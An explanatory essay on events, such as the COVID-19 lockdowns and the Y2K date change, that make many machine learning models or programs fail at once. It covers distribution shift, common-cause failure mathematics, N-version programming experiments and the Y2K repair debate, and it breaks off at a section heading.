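# World events that make many machine learning models fail at once

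## How one event can reach many models

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that engineers fit to past records and then apply to new cases. To catch card fraud, for example, a bank collects old payments labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, and a computer adjusts the function until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. When the bank relies on those scores for next month's payments, it assumes that next month will resemble the months in its records.

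Machine learning models rely on new data resembling the data they were trained on, and usually it roughly does. But an event can change the world so fast that this assumption fails for many models at once, including models whose makers have never dealt with one another, as happened with the COVID-19 pandemic in the spring of 2020. A trigger event is an event outside the model that changes the inputs of many deployments within a short time. A deployment is one use of a model in one product, site or organisation. Many deployments now use the same foundation model, a large general model on which companies build many different products. This raises the question of whether a large change in the world could expose a hidden flaw in one such model everywhere it is used in the same week.

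### A fraud model in the week of a lockdown

*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) lists the everyday facts that a fraud model takes as inputs: the time and amount of the payment, whether the customer paid online, how the terminal read the card, the customer's age and country, the credit limit and the category of shop. Developers often add running totals, such as the number of payments from the account in the last 24 hours, because frauds tend to come in bursts. Human investigators, who consult the cardholder, label payments as fraudulent or genuine.

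Here x stands for these inputs and y for the right answer, fraud or no fraud. Developers usually assume that old and new payments come from the same joint distribution P(x, y). Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x), either factor can change. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, customers buy different things, but any given kind of purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same purchase carries a different risk of fraud.

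Spain's first lockdown began on 15 March 2020. Carvalho, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking the COVID-19 crisis with high-resolution transaction data*, followed it through the card records of the bank BBVA. Year-on-year growth in spending rose by about 8 percentage points in the week before, most likely in anticipation, and then fell by about 60 points. The mix of purchases changed even more. Fashion lost 98% of its market share and restaurants 88%, while small food shops more than tripled theirs. In Switzerland, card data in *Monitoring consumption Switzerland* put the online share of non-food retail spending at 8% in 2019 and 53% during the first lockdown. (Part of that jump is a shrinking total: spending in the category fell by 55% while its online part almost tripled.)

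Within days of lockdown, a fraud model fitted to 2019 records had to score payments quite unlike those it had learned from. This makes the model less accurate even if the relation between purchases and fraud hasn't changed. The model predicts well for kinds of payment that are common in its records but can be close to guessing for rare ones, and a lockdown leads customers to make more of the rare kinds.

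The meaning of the inputs also changed. Spikes in purchases of things like power tools and gardening supplies used to set off alerts, but the lockdown made them ordinary. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* recounts how the fraud-detection vendor Featurespace revised its models in response. Fraudsters changed their habits as well. Annual figures from the British banking trade body UK Finance, in *Criminals exploit Covid-19 pandemic*, show that losses from contactless card fraud fell by 22% in 2020, while cases of impersonation scams, in which the victims hand over the money themselves, almost doubled to 39,364. Medicine offers a clearer example of concept shift, where the right answer changes for the same input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before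 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

The base rate P(y), the share of all payments that are fraudulent, can also change. In the pure case, fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, and only their proportions differ. Strictly, this changes P(y | x) as well, but the bank needs only the new base rate to correct the model's estimates. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model trained on records with one fraud per thousand payments gives a certain payment a 20% chance of being fraud, which is odds of 1 to 4. If fraud doubles to two per thousand, the odds double to about 1 to 2, and the correct figure is about 33%.

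The lockdown changed the real base rate of card fraud less than one might expect. The European Central Bank (2023), in *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*, reports that the value of card payments fell by 6.9% in 2020 and the value of card fraud by 7.7%, so the rate hardly moved, at 0.036%. Australia's rate went from 57.6 to 58.3 cents per $1,000 spent, according to AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan 20*. The types of fraud changed a good deal more. In Australia, skimming and counterfeiting fell by 34%, while fraud without the physical card rose by 4%. Yearly figures can also hide a sharp swing in the rate during the one week when honest spending collapsed, since fraud may not have collapsed with it.

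Real events usually cause more than one type of shift. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) found that the pandemic caused covariate shift in some of the inputs an airline used to price extras, and concept shift in customers' probability of buying. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tested a model of hospital admissions during the pandemic and found it hard to tell which of these two types of shift had worsened its performance.

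The remedy depends on the type of shift. For covariate shift, engineers can reweight the old records so that payments resembling the new ones count for more, which requires no new labels. The Bayes correction handles a shift in the base rate. Concept shift is harder to fix. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers, so engineers need fresh labels. Card fraud labels arrive about a week late on average, according to Lucas and Jurgovsky, so during the first week of a lockdown the bank has very few labelled lockdown payments to learn from.

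In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) fitted a standard fraud model to a French bank's online card payments from 2018. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random fraud above a random honest payment, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 2018 payments held back from training, the model scored 0.90 in one country and 0.94 in another. On the 2020 data, it scored 0.66 and 0.76. The pandemic may not account for all of this severe drop, because the researchers merged separate datasets for the two periods, and fraud would ordinarily have changed over the two years between them. They also tried methods that train only on honest payments and flag whatever looks unusual. One of these scored about 0.62 in the first country in both periods, so it barely changed, but its score was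 low to begin with.

### Shared exposure and shared components

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several units fail together. This can happen to models in two different ways.

Suppose twenty banks have each built their own fraud model. A lockdown changes the habits of all their customers in the same week, and many of the models start making more errors. This is shared exposure, in which different models fail together because the same change in the world affects all of them. The models may have nothing in common except that their makers fitted them to the same conditions, which no longer hold.

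Now suppose that the twenty banks license one model from one vendor. Its code treats an account as dormant after thirty days without an in-shop payment, and treats sudden online activity on a dormant account as suspect. In 2019 hardly any honest customers fit that description, but a month into a lockdown a great many do, and all twenty banks start to block them. The deployments fail together because they have a shared component, which can be the same model, code or training data. The lockdown exposed the dormancy rule as a latent flaw, a fault that was in the model from the start but rarely or never shows on ordinary inputs.

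In the first case, twenty banks have to repair their models at the same time. Each must gather its own recent payments, wait for the labels, retrain and test. Fortune's *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (2020) described retraining on new data as the approach of Feedzai, another fraud-detection company. In the second case, the vendor only has to remove one rule and send out one update, which is a real advantage of sharing. The advantage shrinks if the banks have each adapted the model to their own customers, since each must then check that the update works with its own changes.

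Until someone finds the fault in a shared component, every copy makes the same mistake on the same payment, so one bank's model can't serve as a check on another's. Separate models might fail on different payments. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes a survey that covered 26 banks, in which around 35% reported that the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. Most therefore did not report harm from a shock that reached them all. How much protection separate models give depends on how correlated their failures are.

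The two kinds can also overlap. A lockdown can both outdate the relation between purchases and fraud that the vendor's model learned and expose the flaw in the dormancy rule. Removing the rule then only partly restores performance at the twenty banks, because the rest of the model still needs labels collected since the lockdown began.

### What trigger events change

Trigger events differ in the part of the world that they alter:

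- The calendar: All Saints' Day fell on a Monday in 2021, shops in the Swiss canton of Fribourg closed, and card payments dropped out of their expected range, as *Monitoring consumption Switzerland* records; the Y2K date fault is the famous case.
- Human behaviour: in early 2020 products related to COVID-19 took over Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in less than a week, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.
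- The supply or coding of data: new software at Swiss cash machines widened the range of withdrawals that they reported, enough to inflate the apparent value of withdrawals by 14 percentage points between January and September 2020.
- Physical infrastructure: a power cut turns off traffic lights across a city, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.
- The facts themselves: a country elects a new president, and a language model with an earlier knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing, goes on naming the old one.

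Some of these events are known years ahead, so model owners can look for faults beforehand by setting a test system's clock forward or feeding in invented data. Others come with little or no notice. Spain's lockdown began about a day after it was announced. Shoppers had begun to change their habits a week earlier, but one batch of fraud labels takes about that long to arrive. Still other events are known in advance only to some people. Those who replace a cash machine's software know the date, but the owner of a model that depends on the machine's data may learn of the change only when the numbers look odd.

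The effects also depend on whether a model stops or gives wrong outputs. When a program crashes or a driverless car halts in the road, the failure is obvious, and a person, a simple rule or another model takes over. The danger is then that thousands of deployments need the same few people in the same hour. A fraud model instead keeps returning a score for any payment, however strange, and a meaningless score looks the same as a meaningful one. Customers with blocked cards will complain quickly, but missed frauds stay unknown until cardholders or investigators find them.

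Engineers can shorten that wait by watching the inputs instead of the errors. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe one method, which is to train a second model to tell which of two days a payment came from. The more accurate this model is, the more the two days differ, and the method requires no fraud labels. In ordinary times, it mostly separates Sundays and public holidays from working days. But a change in the inputs doesn't always make the original model less accurate. Duckworth and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy in March 2020, during the first weeks of the pandemic, although the patients arriving at their hospital and its procedures had already changed.

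### Kinds of evidence

There are four main kinds of evidence on models failing together, and each has limits. Probability theory can give the exact chance of a joint failure if the strength of the link between the failures is known, but it usually isn't. Case records of date faults are concrete, but they mostly concern conventional software, and faults that programmers repaired in time leave little trace. Measurements from before and after an event follow a real model through a real shock, though they tend to come from one site and also reflect everything else that changed in those months. Surveys cover many organisations at once and indicate the direction of an effect, but not much about its size. The Bank of England cautions that its figures do not show the extent of the effects "beyond small or large".

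Controlled tests can hold a model fixed and vary the data, which makes it easier to identify what caused a failure, but the experimenters choose the change, and it may differ from the changes that real events bring. Incidents show whole fleets of identical systems encountering something unexpected, but there are few of them, and often the company that ran the system also wrote the account. Of these three kinds of evidence, only scenario arguments deal directly with events larger than any so far, so nobody has been able to check them against an outcome.

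## The probability of failing together

Engineers often install two or three units in safety systems where one would do, so that another can take over when one fails. This doesn't help when a single cause disables all of them. The nuclear industry has led the work on this problem, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The mathematics engineers developed for pumps and valves also applies to machine learning models.

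### The beta-factor model

Suppose that each unit fails with probability Q when someone needs it. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of these failures have a common cause, which disables every unit at once, while the remaining 1 − β strike each unit separately. Two units can therefore fail together either by coincidence or through the common cause:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the coincidence term is 0.000081 and the common-cause term is 0.001, so the probability that both units fail is about 0.0011. For independent units it would be 0.0001. Common causes therefore make joint failure about eleven times as likely, even though they account for only a tenth of each unit's failures. Adding a third unit hardly helps, because it shrinks only the coincidence term, which is already small.

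*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4, so a value of 0.1 is not pessimistic. It also cites the example of a system that works as long as two of its three units do, and that must fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands. If the units failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. With realistic common causes, each has to fail on less than 0.5% of them.

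The model also assumes that β stays the same as the units improve, and Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether it does. This assumption may not hold for machine learning. A bank that trains its fraud model on more payments from ordinary months may halve the model's everyday errors without improving its performance in a lockdown. β would then rise even though the overall error rate fell.

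Engineers also have to decide which units could fail from the same cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for components with similar missions, manufacturers, maintenance and environments. Twenty banks that license the same fraud model match on all four, and they would still share a mission and an environment if each had its own model.

The beta-factor model is crude for large groups because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit. The NRC handbook also lists the alpha-factor model, which has separate terms for failures of two units, three units and so on. A real trigger event would probably make failure much more likely across a thousand deployments without making it certain in any of them.

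### A thousand deployments

In a hypothetical example, a thousand deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in any given week. If they fail independently, about 10 fail in a typical week, with a standard deviation of about 3, and weeks with more than 20 failures are very rare.

Now suppose each week has a 0.2% chance of a trigger event that makes each deployment fail with probability 80%. In all other weeks the failure rate is 0.84%. The average rate is still 0.998 × 0.84% + 0.002 × 80%, or about 1%, which gives about 10 failures a week. But the standard deviation is now about 35, and roughly once in ten years about 800 deployments fail together.

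The average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Ten failures a week for 500 weeks add up to 5,000, and 8.4 a week for 499 weeks plus 800 in the remaining week add up to nearly the same total. The people who take over from failed systems could handle the steady pattern, but they would face a long queue in the week of the event.

Monitoring the deployments for a year probably won't reveal the problem either, because there is a 90% chance that no trigger event occurs in that time. In that case the operator would see about 8.4 failures a week, with a standard deviation of about 3, which is what independent deployments of a slightly better model would produce.

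The correlation between any two deployments is about 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always fail together. That looks weak, but its effect grows with the size of the group. For n deployments with failure rate p and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.13, the second factor is about 130. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the correlation multiplies it by about 11. With only two deployments, the same correlation would raise it by about 6%.

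Even someone who knew the average and the correlation would not know how bad the worst week could be. A milder event that comes about once a year can produce nearly the same statistics:

| | Independent | Rare, severe event | Yearly, milder event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure rate | 1% | 0.84% | 0.5% |
| Chance of an event in a given week | none | 0.2% | 2% |
| Failure rate during the event | n/a | 80% | 26% |
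| Mean failures per week | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 35 | 36 |
| Pairwise correlation | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Failures in the week of the event | n/a | about 800 | about 260 |

The calculation follows a hardware model that R. P. Hughes published in 1987 and that Littlewood later extended. Hughes considered identical pumps in environments that vary in how stressful they are. Within any one environment the pumps fail independently, but an engineer who sees one pump fail has reason to think that the environment is a stressful one, and so that the next pump will fail too. If p is the average failure rate and V is the variance of the failure rate across environments, then

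P(second fails, given that the first failed) = p + V/p

In the invented example, the environments are weeks. One deployment's failure makes it more likely that the week has a trigger event, because 16% of all failures occur in the one week in 500 that has one. Once one deployment has failed, the chance that another given deployment fails in the same week is therefore about 13.5%, compared with an average of 1%.

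### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Pumps of one design share weaknesses, so using different designs might make them less likely to fail together. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. This was long too expensive for most uses, but language models have now made programs cheap to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments. If one language model writes all the versions, they have that model in common.

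The method would work extremely well if separately written programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why one shouldn't expect this, even if the teams never communicate. They imagined the population of all programs that programmers might write for a task, and defined θ(x) as the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

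P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. If the programs failed independently, the probability of failing together would be only (E[θ])². The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and in practice some inputs are harder than others. A low failure rate doesn't imply independence, since very reliable programs may all fail on the same few inputs.

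*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. Two others together make up 0.85% of use, and 60% of programs fail on one and 70% on the other. A program drawn at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs drawn at random fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

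The same reasoning applies to models that different companies train for the same task, except that Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the mix of inputs stays constant. A trigger event can change the mix so that inputs most models get wrong become common, even though none of those inputs has become harder.

A majority vote gives only limited protection. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and calculated that a vote among five programs would cut failures about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the cut would be more than a hundred thousandfold. They had no data on the real spread, but they also proved that, whatever the spread, if more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail on it.

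The trigger event in the invented example has this effect if an organisation runs three of the deployments side by side and goes by the majority. In event weeks, the vote fails 90% of the time, whereas a single deployment fails 80% of the time. Over all weeks, the three-way vote still cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.2%, but the rate would be 0.03% if the deployments failed independently. Five deployments bring it to about 0.19%. With more than five, the rate rises back towards 0.2%, the chance of the event itself.

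All of this assumes that the models fail independently once the input is known. Copies of a single model fail on the same inputs, so a vote among them achieves nothing. In ordinary weeks, different inputs keep copies from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues cite field records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults show only in particular states and the two machines were rarely in the same state. In an experiment they also cite, researchers reran failed programs on slightly altered inputs, and the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A trigger event weakens this protection by giving many copies similar inputs at once.

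### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) described the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to determine from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

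Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Given their individual failure rates, programs that failed independently would have failed together on only about 125 cases. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

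Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in pure mathematics but does on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the faults didn't come from a single classroom.

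About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson supports the second idea, because extensive testing of eight programs was unlikely to find the faults that made them fail together. Similarly, developers who test machine learning models on ordinary data may find each model's peculiar errors but miss a weakness that rival models share and that appears only under unusual conditions.

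Majority voting greatly reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000 on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 4 in 100,000. The improvement would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently, with a failure rate of roughly 1 in a million. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

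### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the work a casual classroom exercise and said that the task was too small to allow much diversity, that 200 tests were far too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own study, six teams wrote a program in six languages, and only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

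Knight and Leveson replied that one should instead count failures on the same input, because these are what matter for a vote and different faults can cause them. Some of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no statistical test of independence in the published papers on the six-language study. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its teams less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's short specification had. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.

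Knight and Leveson have the stronger case that separately written programs do not fail independently. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities later reached the same conclusion, and its team included John Kelly, one of the critics. The critics' objections about scale are stronger, because student programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence of how strongly the failures of large industrial systems depend on one another. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications. They argued only that analysts should not assume independence when calculating the benefits of N-version programming, not that the method doesn't work.

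### Making systems differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to teams that choose their own methods and happen to differ. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

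P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood thinks this may be very rare in practice. Even so, when there is no reason to prefer either method, a mixed pair, with one unit of each type, is on average at least as reliable as a matched pair, with two units of the same type. In his worked example, which uses hypothetical data, units of the two types fail 18% and 16% of the time. A mixed pair fails 6.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for the matched pairs. If failures were independent, the mixed pair would fail 2.9% of the time.

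Fraud detection offers a possible case. The standard model and one of the methods trained only on honest payments held up very differently on the French bank's 2020 data from one country, which suggests that they find different things hard. But the steadier method was also weak to begin with, and a unit that fails often can cost more than its diversity is worth. (How far models differ on changed data when only their training runs differ is a separate question, which needs controlled tests.)

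Keeping teams separate also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in several families of aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, and using different programming languages doesn't protect against a mistaken requirement that every team shares.

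### Events with no record

Using any of these models for a trigger event requires knowing how likely the event is and how many deployments would fail if it happened. Littlewood's method keeps the two separate, which is useful because they need different evidence. Engineers can sometimes estimate how many deployments would fail by simulating the event and running the machine learning model on the results, but they can't learn how likely the event is by testing the model.

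Past records don't help much with rare events. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. By the same reasoning, it would take about 2,300 weeks, or 44 years, without a trigger event to be 99% confident that the chance of one is less than 0.2% a week. Adding deployments doesn't shorten the time needed, because a thousand deployments running for a year all go through the same 52 weeks. The calculation also assumes that the chance of an event stays constant for those 44 years, during which the models and the world would change many times.

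Statistical formulas can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Littlewood estimates the probability of each kind of environment by adding one to the number of times it has occurred, then dividing by the total number of observations plus the number of kinds. Suppose that 500 weeks have passed without a trigger event. An analyst who lists two kinds of week, ordinary and lockdown, gets 1/502 for a lockdown, or about 0.2%. An analyst who lists ordinary weeks and nine kinds of disaster gets 9/510 for all the disasters together, or about 1.8%. Both analysts use the same records, and neither allows for a disaster that isn't on the list. In an environment with no data, the matching formula for the failure rate gives exactly one half for every model.

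In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods can't establish the extreme reliability needed in software that lives depend on, and that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent at that level.

Some decisions can be made without knowing the probability of the event. If a lockdown would disable 80% of deployments under one design and 30% under another, and the two designs cost the same and perform equally well in ordinary weeks, the second is better however likely a lockdown is. But if the second design costs more, how much the extra protection is worth to the owner depends on the chance of a lockdown.

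## Date faults from Y2K to 2038

The calendar is the clearest trigger event because it reaches every copy of a program at a time known years ahead. Most recorded date faults are in conventional software, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. These faults are easier to study than those in machine learning models because someone can usually find the faulty line of code.

### The two-digit year

Business programs of the 1960s often stored a date as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, so 14 March 1965 became 650314. Much of the data came on punched cards that held 80 characters, and leaving out the "19" saved two per date. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) calls this a sensible decision at the time. Programmers kept using two-digit years after punched cards fell out of use, partly because new programs had to work with old data and partly because few programmers expected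 their work to still be running in 2000.

The missing century mostly causes problems in programs that calculate with dates rather than only print them. To find someone's age, such a program subtracts the two-digit year of birth from the two-digit current year. For a person born in 1965, that gives 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 0 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Some programs would stop at a negative age, while others would drop the minus sign and continue with 65. The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated 2000 as 1900, so it listed a child born in 1995 as 95 years old, and the parents lost a family subsidy.

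Two-digit years also break comparisons between dates. Because 00 is less than 99, a card that expires in 2000 seems to have already expired in 1999. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because the 99 in its date made it look like the latest bulletin. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, or a hundred years' rental at $2.50 a day.

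Some programmers also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year because they knew only part of the rule. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. Programmers who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right, while those who also knew the rule about 100, but not the one about 400, got it wrong.

These latent flaws appeared early wherever a program handled an unusual date. In 1992, a 104-year-old woman in Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". Programs that worked with future dates had to handle 2000 before it arrived. The consultancy Gartner estimated that only about 10% of Y2K problems would occur on 1 January 2000, with 35% during 1999 and 55% later in 2000.

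A leap-year fault at an aluminium plant in 1996 is a small example of a shared component failing. The plant's control system subtracted the number of days already counted from 366 and expected a positive result. On 31 December, the 366th day of the year, it got zero and shut everything down, which damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand. The account that Thomas quotes places the first plant in both Western Australia and New Zealand. New Zealand is more likely, because it is two hours ahead of Tasmania, which would have given the staff there their warning, while Western Australia is three hours behind.

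In 1999 the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center warned that backups for such controllers had a similar design and would fail in the same way.

### Finding and repairing the faults

The most thorough repair was to rewrite every date with a four-digit year, but all the systems that exchanged dates then had to change together. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two-digit years and had the program infer the century, for example by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Two companies with different windows can place the same date in different centuries. The program also fails again when its window ends, as it would in 2020 in this example. Thomas notes that nobody knows how many such systems are still running.

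Basic testing was easy, because engineers could set a system's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watch what happened. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In mid-1998, a Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault.

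Nobody knew in advance how common such faults were. Research from 1997 found that around 5% of embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) failed tests, as did a much higher share of sophisticated ones. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but that by the last quarter of 1999 the prediction had fallen to 0.001%.

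Some widely used products did have the fault. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not accept cards expiring in 2000, which affected 1.3 million outlets worldwide. Visa asked its member banks to temporarily stop issuing these cards, then prepared to charge banks monthly until they fixed the problem.

Estimates of the total cost vary widely:

| Source of the estimate | United States | World |
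|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | n/a |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | n/a |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | n/a | $500 billion |

Thomas gives a range of $300–500 billion for the worldwide cost of Y2K work but warns that the evidence behind it is poor. Organisations often estimated their costs at a flat rate of about a dollar per line of code. Many also replaced old equipment at the same time, so part of the money paid for improvements they would have wanted anyway.

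### What failed around 1 January 2000

The Senate committee counted hundreds of problems in the weeks after the date change, most of them quickly corrected and none seriously disruptive. In several cases, copies of the same product failed together. Wind-shear alarms at six large American airports displayed an error message as the year changed, and technicians took just over two hours to restart them all. About ten minutes after midnight, weather displays of the same make failed at 16 flight service stations. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to the payment software CyberCash charged customers twice.

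In December 1999, a few days before the new year, card machines made by Racal began rejecting cards in Britain because some of the machines looked four working days ahead when processing a payment. Retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales, although Racal had run a major Y2K programme.

Repairs caused some of the failures. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it got only a little data, from five satellites.

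The record has gaps, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their faults. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Some recorded incidents may have been less serious than they sound. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the Senate committee describes the Spanish cases as problems with non-critical computer systems. The committee could not verify the incidents on its list first-hand.

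### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Before the date change, the economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press that the bug might never cause trouble. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the money spent on it was wasted. He accepted that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but thought most organisations should have protected a few critical systems and otherwise waited to "fix on failure", as they do with ordinary software bugs.

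His main evidence is that countries which did little to prepare also had few failures. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Small businesses in the United States were also poorly prepared, but few reported trouble.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe were less vulnerable because they depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that, on the standard account, less advanced countries should have had more trouble because they relied more on old mainframes and code.

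The other reply is that latecomers benefited from work done elsewhere. Suppliers corrected their most widely used products for all their customers, and automated tools cut the cost of a repair from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies. The Senate committee also thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work late starters did in the last two months of 1999, and how much multinational companies had done to prepare the countries they operated in. Many organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Quiggin objects that shared work can't explain the outcome if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't wait, if waiting worked for Italy.

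The first objection is strong against the more alarming predictions about embedded chips, which turned out to be wrong, but weaker for software that many organisations shared, because one repair by the supplier fixed every copy. Waiting is cheap only if somebody else pays for the tools first. Italy may also be a poorer example of inaction than Quiggin suggests. IDC's figures imply that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, compared with about $195 in the United States, though IDC also estimated that the United States had spent most of its Y2K money before that year.

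Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available beforehand. If 35% of failures were due in 1999, there should have been about twice as many in 2000, and since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if failures are independent, seeing none in 1999 is compatible at the 95% level with an expected count of up to three that year, and therefore about six in 2000. Common causes would make the uncertainty larger. Many of the systems that came through 1999 had also been repaired, so they are poor evidence of what would have happened without repairs.

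Defenders of the spending also made weak arguments. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported that Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on the subject, cited private companies' spending as independent proof that the federal money was well spent, because boards of directors "would not permit" waste on that scale. Quiggin's account of incentives undermines this argument. Managers risked blame and a lawsuit if they skipped the repairs and something failed, but if they overspent, they could always credit the repairs for the quiet New Year. Private companies faced the same pressures as government agencies, so their spending was not an independent check.

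Doing nothing would probably have caused harm, given the faults found in tests, but the late starters also had good results, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Comparing countries can't show how much was necessary, because they differed in their software, their spending and how honestly they reported failures. Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it is reasonable for a cash register or a bus ticket machine, but it depends on someone noticing the failure.

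### The Sheffield screening error

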